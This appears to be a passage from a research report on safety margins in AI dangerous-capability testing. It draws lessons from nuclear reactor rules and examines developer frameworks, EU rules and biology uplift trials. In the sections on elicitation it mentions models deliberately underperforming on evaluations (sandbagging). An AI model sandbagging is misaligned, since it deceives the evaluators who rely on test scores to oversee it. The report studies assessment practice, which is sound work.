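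The old margins had also compensated for an error in the approved methods. Researchers discovered that one formula could overstate how quickly heat left the fuel, making the reactor look safer than it was. The Commission let companies keep using the formula in existing calculations because the other assumptions were so cautious. If a company made changes that lowered its calculated temperature by 50°F or more, it had to stop using the formula wherever the formula understated the danger. This is good evidence for leaving a margin for unknown errors, and for looking for those errors before reducing the margin.

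Companies must report errors in both directions. If corrections change the calculated temperature by more than 50°F in total, the company has 30 days to tell the Commission. Opposite corrections don't cancel out, so raising the result by 40°F and then lowering it by 40°F counts as a change of 80°F. The Commission reasoned that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model.

The change is not evidence that realistic calculations prevented accidents. The Commission considered large pipe breaks so unlikely that the choice of method would have little effect on public risk, and it acknowledged that some plants might end up with less cooling capacity. Many companies had little reason to switch, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) reported that most evaluations still used Appendix K more than a decade later.

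The July 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* still allowed both methods, with the same 2,200°F limit. That month the Commission proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The overhaul was not yet final in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a narrower rule as the first major reactor change completed under a presidential order to speed up licensing.

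### What carries over to AI

AI assessors can avoid compounding conservative estimates without any operating data. If they want a cautious figure for the risk of a cyberattack, they can use calibrated inputs and take an upper percentile of the final result. They need to consider whether the inputs are independent. If one flawed testing method has made a model look more dangerous than it is at several steps of an attack, the errors will be in the same direction, and the true upper percentile will be closer to the product of the inputs' upper percentiles.

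The ranking problem also applies to AI. Suppose a company runs ten tests of a model's biological abilities and two of its hacking abilities, and reports the most alarming result from each set. Biology may look more dangerous only because the company tested it more, just as a chemical could look worse after tests on more species. Developers could copy the nuclear rule on errors by reporting every large correction to an assessment, whether it raises or lowers the estimated risk.

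AI developers would have a harder time reducing their margins than reactor engineers did. Reactor engineers could test cooling systems in small-scale experiments, check the results in larger ones and use what they learned for decades. AI developers can measure what a model does in a test, but they have little data on how often people will attempt a catastrophic attack with it or how often those attempts will succeed. Attackers can also change their methods after seeing a company's safeguards, and a new model may replace the tested one within months.

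In this respect, AI assessment is closer to reactor safety in 1974 than in 1988, and the Commission's reasoning would favour large margins until there is better evidence. But the Commission applied its margins to a temperature that reactor designs had to stay below. It estimated the probability of an accident separately, and being cautious about temperature was no reason to inflate that probability.

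## Where are safety margins built into AI capability tests?

AI developers plan to act before a model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation reaches the level they consider dangerous, much as reactor designers have to keep a calculated temperature below a fixed limit. But test scores tend to understate what a model can do, so the gap between the score that triggers action and the dangerous level provides a safety margin only if it is larger than this known error.

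### Why a low score proves little

A model that completes a hacking task can do that task, barring luck or a leaked answer, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. The tester may have written a poor prompt, left out a tool, or marked a correct answer wrong because of its formatting. The model may have given up early, refused, or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the abilities that could emerge in real use.

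The elicitation gap can be very large. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts at each task. On another set of research tasks, a Claude model that had scored 0.51 in METR's testing scored 0.21 in Anthropic's, although Anthropic warned that the two figures weren't directly comparable. These are striking cases, so they don't show how large the gap usually is.

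A test score sets a lower bound on how well a model can do the tested tasks, but not on how much harm it could help cause. A model that answers every written question about growing a virus may still be unable to help a novice whose cultures keep dying. The same score can therefore overstate the danger even when it understates the model's ability.

### Correction and conservatism

Suppose a developer believes that a model that can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks would be dangerous. After the developer tested its last five models, better prompts and tools raised their scores by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percentage points, an average of 15. The developer expects the next model's gain to resemble one of those five, each equally likely.

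If a new model scores 40% on a test and the developer's best estimate of its full ability is 55%, reporting 40% would understate that ability. Reporting 55% corrects the score by 15 points but adds no safety margin, because the developer believes that figure. Reporting 65%, on the assumption that the largest past gap will recur, would add a conservative margin of 10 points to the best estimate.

The same reasoning applies to the score at which the developer sets its alarm.

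| Test score | Best estimate of full ability | Chance that full ability is 60% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 0 in 5 |
| 35% | 50% | 1 in 5 |
| 40% | 55% | 2 in 5 |
| 45% | 60% | 3 in 5 |
| 50% | 65% | 4 in 5 |

An alarm at 50% would probably go off only after a model is already dangerous, even though it is ten points below the danger level of 60%. An alarm at 45% offsets the average gap of 15 points but leaves no safety margin, while one at 35% leaves a margin of ten points. Even an alarm at 30% might go off too late, because five past models are too few to rule out a gap of 30 points.

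The table also shows why the best estimate of ability isn't enough for a decision. A model that scores 40% is probably below the danger level, but there is a 40% chance that it isn't. Even with no deliberate caution added, that probability could be far above the threshold for adding safeguards if missing a dangerous model would be much worse than adding safeguards unnecessarily.

Developers also have to revise the correction as their testing improves. If new prompts raise scores by 10 points, the average gap falls from 15 points to 5. A developer that still adds 15 points is then conservative by 10, perhaps without realising it.

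### Drawing out the model's full ability

OpenAI's policy is to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best tools available. If the company plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), testers should also consider retraining the model, because attackers could do the same. The aim is to approximate the high end of what attackers could get the model to do.

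Whether the high end is conservative depends on who is attacking. It probably overstates what a lone amateur would manage. But if a thousand groups try to misuse a model, the most skilled may matter more than the typical one, so the high end may be accurate.

The released product has refusals and monitoring, so the score of a test version without refusals also doesn't measure the product's risk. Suppose the test version completes 40% of dangerous tasks and the released version completes 2% for ordinary users, but determined attackers can get the released version to complete 30%. A release decision about determined attackers should use the 30% figure. OpenAI assesses safeguards in a separate report, which allows for this adjustment.

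Testers can also allow several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because someone could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate. Such a model would pass about 65% of the time, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. This is a fair correction for a hacker, who can see which attempt worked and ignore the rest. A novice trying to grow a pathogen may not know which of ten sets of instructions is right, and could lose weeks on each wrong one. Counting the best of ten would overstate how much the model helps that person.

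### Easier tasks and earlier alarms

Developers can't ask a model to carry out a real biological attack, so they test it on parts of one. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and include questions about fixing laboratory problems. A model that can't answer these questions probably can't help a novice much, but it may still fail in practice even if it answers them correctly. Anthropic has similarly treated consistent success in hacking challenges as a minimum requirement for helping with real attacks, because real systems run more complex software and resist repeated break-ins.

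Capability tests that leave out real-world difficulties overstate how dangerous a model is. Nobody knows by how much, because finding out would mean testing the same models on the real task.

OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its safety advisers then review the results and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. An early alarm is easy to justify when it leads only to more testing, because spending two weeks on further tests requires much weaker evidence of danger than delaying a product by two months.

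### Allowing for progress before the next test

A model can become more dangerous after its assessment as people find better ways to use it, and the developer's next model may already be stronger before anyone tests it. If scores rise by an average of eight points between tests, the developer in the example would have to lower its alarm threshold from 45% to 37% to account for expected progress. Only a threshold below 37% would include a safety margin.

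Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, defined its safety margin in terms of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed to set its warning thresholds so that a model would reach them with one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

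Suppose a model was just over six times short, so it narrowly avoided the alarm. After fourfold growth, it would be about 1.5 times short at the next test. Only that last factor of 1.5 could be a safety margin, and Anthropic intended it to let training continue while testers worked. If training used all of it, no margin would be left for surprises. The buffer was also hard to apply, because nobody could confirm that a score meant "six times short" without training the larger model or extrapolating from smaller ones.

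Anthropic later replaced the fixed buffer with a written argument. The March 2025 version of its policy, quoted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer), called for a report making the case that a capability threshold was "sufficiently far away". Assessors could use any relevant evidence, but the policy no longer stated a distance that outsiders could check. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in 2026.

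### The European Union's safety-margin provision

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Measure 4.1 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and take into account:

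- changes in the danger itself, such as a model improving after its assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or the past inaccuracy of similar assessments
- weaknesses in the safeguards, which attackers might get around or switch off

The measure sets no minimum size for the safety margin and doesn't separate correction from conservatism. If a company's past assessments were 15 points too low on average, adding 15 points to the next one only makes it accurate, yet the company could describe the whole amount as a safety margin. Reporting the correction and any extra caution separately would be more informative.

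The Code sensibly requires companies to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is first, and to apply the safety margin afterwards, when they decide whether to accept the risk. A company could therefore give a calibrated estimate and still meet the requirement. But the Code also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", and a reader can't tell how much caution is built into a word like that.

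Another part of the Code addresses the elicitation gap directly by requiring companies to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to try to prevent the model from sandbagging. The better they do this, the smaller the safety margin they have to add afterwards.

Companies report details of their safety margins to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They only have to publish a summary of the report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may never learn how large a margin was.

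The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies that sign can show they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, while others have to show it another way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. The AI Act is binding, and the AI Office has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company that signed the Code but left out the margin would not automatically be breaking the law, but it would lose its simplest way of showing compliance.

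### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their margins

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for European and Californian law, commits it to "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. As an example, the framework says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. This margin affects how OpenAI classifies a model but doesn't change the model's test score.

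In one place, the older Preparedness Framework comes closer to a conservative estimate: if testers suspect a model of sandbagging and can't overcome it, one option is to use a conservative upper bound on how well the model would have done if it had tried. That may be reasonable when the measured score is almost worthless, but readers need to know the figure is an upper bound.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. That month the company announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra had them (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

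Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more on early warnings. It defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main paths the company can foresee. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", which a model should trigger if it might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company calls the gap between the two levels its "safety buffer". If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

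Google DeepMind can also reset an alert that has gone off, if it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This could be sensible, since an alert that goes off for a clearly harmless model was probably set too low. But the company making that judgement also wants to release the model. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the new version better overall but still dependent on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. Publishing the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change would help outsiders check the decision.

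In the framework, Google DeepMind also argues that tests should be conservative to allow for an elicitation gap, because other groups may work much harder at drawing out dangerous abilities than it does when assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into speeding that up than it does. There it may also rely on evidence of how much its models have sped up its own work. In this report's terms, the company is mostly describing a correction, which it reduces where it expects the gap to be small.

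### Who puts a number on the margin?

Neither OpenAI's rule for accepting risk nor Google DeepMind's description of its buffer specifies how large a safety margin should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its standard was that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

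All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This makes a safety margin hard to check even where a company has one. If a company hasn't defined the level of risk it wants to avoid, outsiders can't work out how far below that level it acts.

A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would still score only 54% overall and 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. They also predate the 2026 policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but those policies still describe their margins as "appropriate" or "adequate". These terms are harder to dispute than a specific number, such as the factor of six that Anthropic has since abandoned.

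### Are the margins too small?

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend building "adequate margins of safety" into thresholds to allow for uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards. They would rather set "good, not perfect" thresholds soon and err on the side of safety where data are scarce. One reason is that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very wide range instead of a clear cutoff.

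This supports conservative thresholds, not inflated estimates. Raman and colleagues also want assessors to quantify how likely and how severe the harms are. But their summary doesn't define "adequate", so a company could claim to follow the advice with almost any margin.

Collman and colleagues reviewed five developer policies from 2023 to 2025 in an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as their personal views. They think the policies imply far more confidence than the evidence supports. They object when companies write about models that "pose" a risk but mean models that the company has assessed as posing one, because this wording leaves out the possibility that the assessment missed something.

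Suppose 20 of every 100 models at a certain stage are dangerous, and a test misses a quarter of the dangerous ones but never raises a false alarm. It will clear 80 harmless models and 5 dangerous ones, so a cleared model still has a 5 in 85 chance, or about 6%, of being dangerous. Under Google DeepMind's 2026 policy, a model's risk is acceptable if its assessment indicates that it has reached none of the listed levels. The early alerts should reduce the number of misses, but this rule doesn't require the company to estimate the chance that a cleared model is dangerous.

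Some of the criticism is now out of date. Collman and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's 2023 policy, but the 2025 version explicitly treats test results as a lower bound. They also found that no policy included a process for producing probabilities. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, though this still falls short of the published figures that Collman and colleagues want.

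Their objection that the policies neglect unknown dangers has held up better. They point out that the oil industry investigates accidents and near misses partly to find and document previously unknown risks.

Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with the current level of understanding. Yet they ask developers for "well-calibrated risk estimates" rather than deliberately high ones, because they expect honest figures to be alarming enough to justify stopping.

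### Can an alarm go off too early?

If a test is so easy that nearly every new model passes it, a pass no longer helps separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a developer can choose between two alarms.

| Alarm | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 11% |
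| Higher | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 33% |

Before any test, each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. When the alarm with the very low threshold goes off, that chance rises only to 11%, so executives learn almost nothing from it. They may start to ignore the alarm or reset its threshold.

The very low alarm catches the tenth dangerous model, but it also flags 63 more harmless ones. This is worth it only if missing a dangerous model does more harm than 63 unnecessary responses. That could easily be true if the danger is a pandemic and the response is another week of tests, but it is less obvious if each response delays a useful medical model by months.

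A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by following an easy test with a harder one. The easy test rules out the capability in weak models with little effort, and the harder test distinguishes among the rest. OpenAI's 2026 framework likewise says that some tests can help rule out a capability threshold, although passing them doesn't show that a model has reached it. Once every leading model passes the easy test, the developer needs good evidence from the harder one, or another argument for why its model is safe.

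In 2025, developers often didn't explain how their test results supported their conclusions about risk. OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. The company said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why it thought they weren't already there. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area and published results from six multiple-choice tests, without comparing them with human scores or saying what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its level of concern for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what its test thresholds meant. It had earlier said that one of its biology tests had become so easy for models that it could no longer rule out danger. When it reported Claude 4's results on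 that test, it said the models were below the threshold without mentioning this problem.

Because of these omissions, readers can't tell whether a company added a generous margin, corrected only for the expected elicitation gap, or did neither. The omissions don't show that the models were dangerous. A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing, before testing, the score that would change its conclusion, the elicitation gap it expects and the extra margin it has chosen.

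## What does "we cannot rule it out" say about the risk?

In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Two months later, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on ChatGPT agent for a similar reason. A company that says "we cannot rule it out" explains why it acted, but not how likely the danger is. It could truthfully say this whether it put the chance at 0.1% or 20%.

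### What a rule-out test can show

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails is probably harmless. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is good evidence of danger. Most of the company's tests were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they usually need human participants.

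Passing a rule-out test removes a reason for thinking that a model is safe, but doesn't show that it is dangerous. How far a pass should raise the estimated risk depends on how often harmless models pass too. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds of danger after a pass = odds before × (chance a dangerous model passes / chance a harmless model passes)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, and a dangerous model would pass the test 98% of the time.

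| Chance that a harmless model passes | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 95% | 2% | 5.1% |

If a model passed the test in any of these rows, the company would have to say that it couldn't rule out the danger, yet the risk ranges from 5.1% to 34%. The last row describes a saturated test, which nearly every new model passes, like the very low alarm in the earlier example. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% before that test would still put it at about 0.1% after a pass, and someone who put it at 20% would raise it to 20.5%.

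Saturation still matters because the company has lost a way to clear its models. If a model had failed the test in the first row, the risk would have fallen to 0.1%, but a saturated test will probably leave it at about 5%.

One of Anthropic's virology tests had saturated by May 2025. Anthropic used the human expert average, 22.1%, as its warning threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged safe to release with ordinary safeguards, had already exceeded it. So when Claude Opus 4 exceeded it too, Anthropic learned almost nothing about whether the new model was dangerous.

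### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic calls the stronger safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy at the time required them if a model reached the relevant capability threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it, as Anthropic explained in its announcement. The burden of proof was therefore on showing that a model was safe. These were some of the results for Claude Opus 4:

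| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological attack | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Concerning if better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 of 33 |

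In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Everyone's plan contained critical failures. The ratio between the scores, 2.53, was below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was sensible with such small groups, because if the internet-only group had scored 22%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9.

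However, the trial could not have reached the upper threshold, because even a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's 25%. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that meant the difference between the two scores, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. By these measures, the trial could have cleared the model but could not have shown that it was dangerous.

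Anthropic also acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker guide to real attacks than it had assumed when setting its thresholds, but it kept similar thresholds "to be conservative". It applied the caution to its rule for when to act and did not adjust the measured result.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model needed the new safeguards, was still investigating, and might return to the old ones. Anthropic said it acted early to be ready before the safeguards were necessary and to start improving them through use. It did claim to have ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. The system card describes the biology tests as a way to reach "a calibrated estimate of risk" but doesn't publish a probability.

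Anthropic described the drawbacks of its safeguards only in general terms. New classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. The company also used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model, including early limits on how fast data could leave its systems. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, said that protecting the model from misuse also took work from busy people in many parts of the company. He thought the policy had led to protection that Anthropic would not otherwise have had, but was "pretty uncertain" whether it had been worth the effort.

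### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology, though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, which is the threshold for that level.

The test results were mixed. On one set of virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, but that test had saturated, since even the older GPT-4o beat the average human expert. On questions about fixing laboratory procedures, the agent scored below the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that depended on finding obscure publications, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside specialists saw substantial potential for it to help people who already had laboratory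 experience, but found that it still made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements could together carry a model across even though each looked minor. This reasoning guards against the mistake of only comparing each model with the one before, which could let a company pass a dangerous level without ever seeing a large jump. But we can't tell from the argument how likely it was that this model had crossed the threshold, because "no definitive evidence" would be true whether the probability was 2% or 80%.

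Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who said that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on biological and nuclear dangers, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI then used almost the same wording when it put GPT-5's reasoning model in the High category.

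### What later trials found

In February 2026, more than nine months after Anthropic's decision, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a "well-resourced randomized controlled trial" whose results were forthcoming. He didn't name the trial, but it was probably the one reported six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

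The research group Active Site ran that trial in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and included Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

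Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

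This result didn't rule out the danger either. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result therefore had a 64% chance of occurring if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if AI made no difference. Someone who had thought those two possibilities equally likely should have lowered the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, which the trial was more likely to detect, the chance should have fallen from 50% to about 22%. The trial was moderately reassuring about large effects and only slightly reassuring about smaller ones.

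AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. However, some participants could find a few of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they had AI.

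Other laboratory studies were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person study by Anthropic that found no evidence that Claude helped, and a ten-person pilot whose results tended to favour AI but were too few to be conclusive.

The gap between computer and laboratory results may exist because novices lack hands-on skill that text can't teach, or because the models gave bad advice, which later models could correct. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for the second explanation in the Active Site records. For one task, 56 people with AI requested the correct materials, but only 12 (21%) succeeded. Their notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong materials and used those. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success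 rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes.

Their reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills. Trials of novices also can't measure how much AI helps people with some training, who, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

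Developers still have to make decisions with weak evidence. For the release of its Beam model, Reflection used a small planning trial that compared Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The company said the results weren't statistically significant and its laboratory trials were at an early stage.

### Was the precaution reasonable?

The results of the 2026 trials can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI made good decisions in 2025, because nobody had them then. A company that takes a precaution against a 20% possibility should expect it to prove unnecessary four times out of five.

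A precaution was justified if the risk, as it looked at the time, was high enough to warrant the cost. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and would stop half of all attacks that used the model, and an attack would do $100 billion of harm. The safeguards are worth the money if the risk of such an attack is above 0.1% a year. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the model can really help novices, and a 1% chance per year of an attack if it can. The risk is then 0.2% a year, so the safeguards are worth the money. If the chance that the model can help is only 5%, the risk is 0.05% and they aren't. "We cannot rule it out" is true in both cases, so it can't justify the safeguards without some idea of the numbers.

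Neither company published those numbers, but what they knew favoured acting. Claude Opus 4 had scored well above its predecessor on several tests, outside specialists were more worried about it, and there was no large laboratory trial to weigh against those warnings. Anthropic expected the safeguards to require a moderate amount of extra computing, and expected to need them soon for other models. It could also remove them later.

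Better evidence would have taken a long time to gather. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new leading models while it was running. Safeguards can also take months to build, so Righetti argues that companies should develop them before a trial shows an urgent need.

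The companies had some reason to wait. Righetti notes that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model after release if it hasn't published the weights, so a few months at a higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The staff who built Anthropic's safeguards could also have worked on other dangers. But these reasons hold only if the companies could be fairly confident that misuse was unlikely. They had just lost some of the tests that had given them that confidence, so on balance both precautions were reasonable.

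The new safeguards would have been just as reasonable if the companies had published a best estimate of 5% or 20%. An estimate would also have kept readers from taking the safeguards as a finding that the models were dangerous, and it would have given the companies a way to reconsider them. A company that removes safeguards only when it can rule out the danger may keep them indefinitely, however burdensome they are, once its models score too high on its tests for the results to rule the danger out.

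### The grey zone

In what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", developers cannot make a good case that the risk is low, but they also cannot convince most people that it is high. He had once imagined that a model would cross a single line, early enough to prevent serious harm and clearly enough to persuade governments to act. After the experience with ASL-3, he called this a mistake and said he expected developers to spend a long time in the grey zone.

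Bayes' rule shows why the zone can be so wide. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and a worried expert starts with 30%. Both would call the risk low at 1% or less and high at 50% or more. Persuading the sceptic that the risk is high would take evidence 99 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. Persuading the expert that the risk is low would take evidence about 42 times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous. Weaker evidence would leave at least one of them unconvinced. The Active Site result was only about one and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds of success.

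Karnofsky concludes that a company shouldn't commit to pausing development alone whenever it can't show that the risk is low. Other developers would carry on, and he expects most people would see the pause as a false alarm. His argument is strongest against precautions that are very burdensome or only work if others join in. It is much weaker against safeguards like those of May 2025, which are light enough for a company to adopt alone. An obvious danger is that companies could misuse the argument, since a company that wants to release a model benefits from describing the evidence as unclear.

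A probability is most useful when a model is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, because it can justify some precautions and not others. A 5% chance that a model is dangerous might justify better classifiers but not a two-year pause. If a company says only that the evidence is inconclusive, nobody can tell which precautions are justified.

### When proof comes too slowly

Because scientists are reluctant to assert an effect before the evidence is strong, a real danger can remain neither established nor ruled out for decades. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. She estimates that scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus. She compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are informative. Both reach the truth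 more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, but people with very different starting beliefs can accept their conclusions.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks these standards are worth keeping. She expects that loosening them across government would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI regulation. But she also thinks that with AI they have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. One trial found that AI tools from early 2025 slightly slowed experienced programmers. When the researchers tried to test tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI.

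The biology trials have the same problem. Active Site tested models from summer 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By November 2026, other researchers had found that newer models avoided some of the errors that had held participants back.

Arrhenius's example shows that a danger can be real long before scientists have established it. It doesn't show how often that happens, because it was chosen with hindsight, and many speculative warnings have turned out to be wrong. An assessor can allow for unproven dangers and keep the same standard of proof by reporting, for example, a 20% chance of danger while agreeing that the danger is unproven.

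Cotra hopes that research can speed up enough to produce a consensus in time. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run before every release. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well. He also expects trials of expert teams to be much more difficult than trials of novices, because experts are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

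## Should developers argue for safety or report their best estimate?

When nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer making a safety case must convince readers that the risk is below some standard, and the case fails if there is too little evidence. In a risk report, the developer can instead acknowledge that the evidence is limited and describe the risk as well as it can.

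### Two burdens of proof

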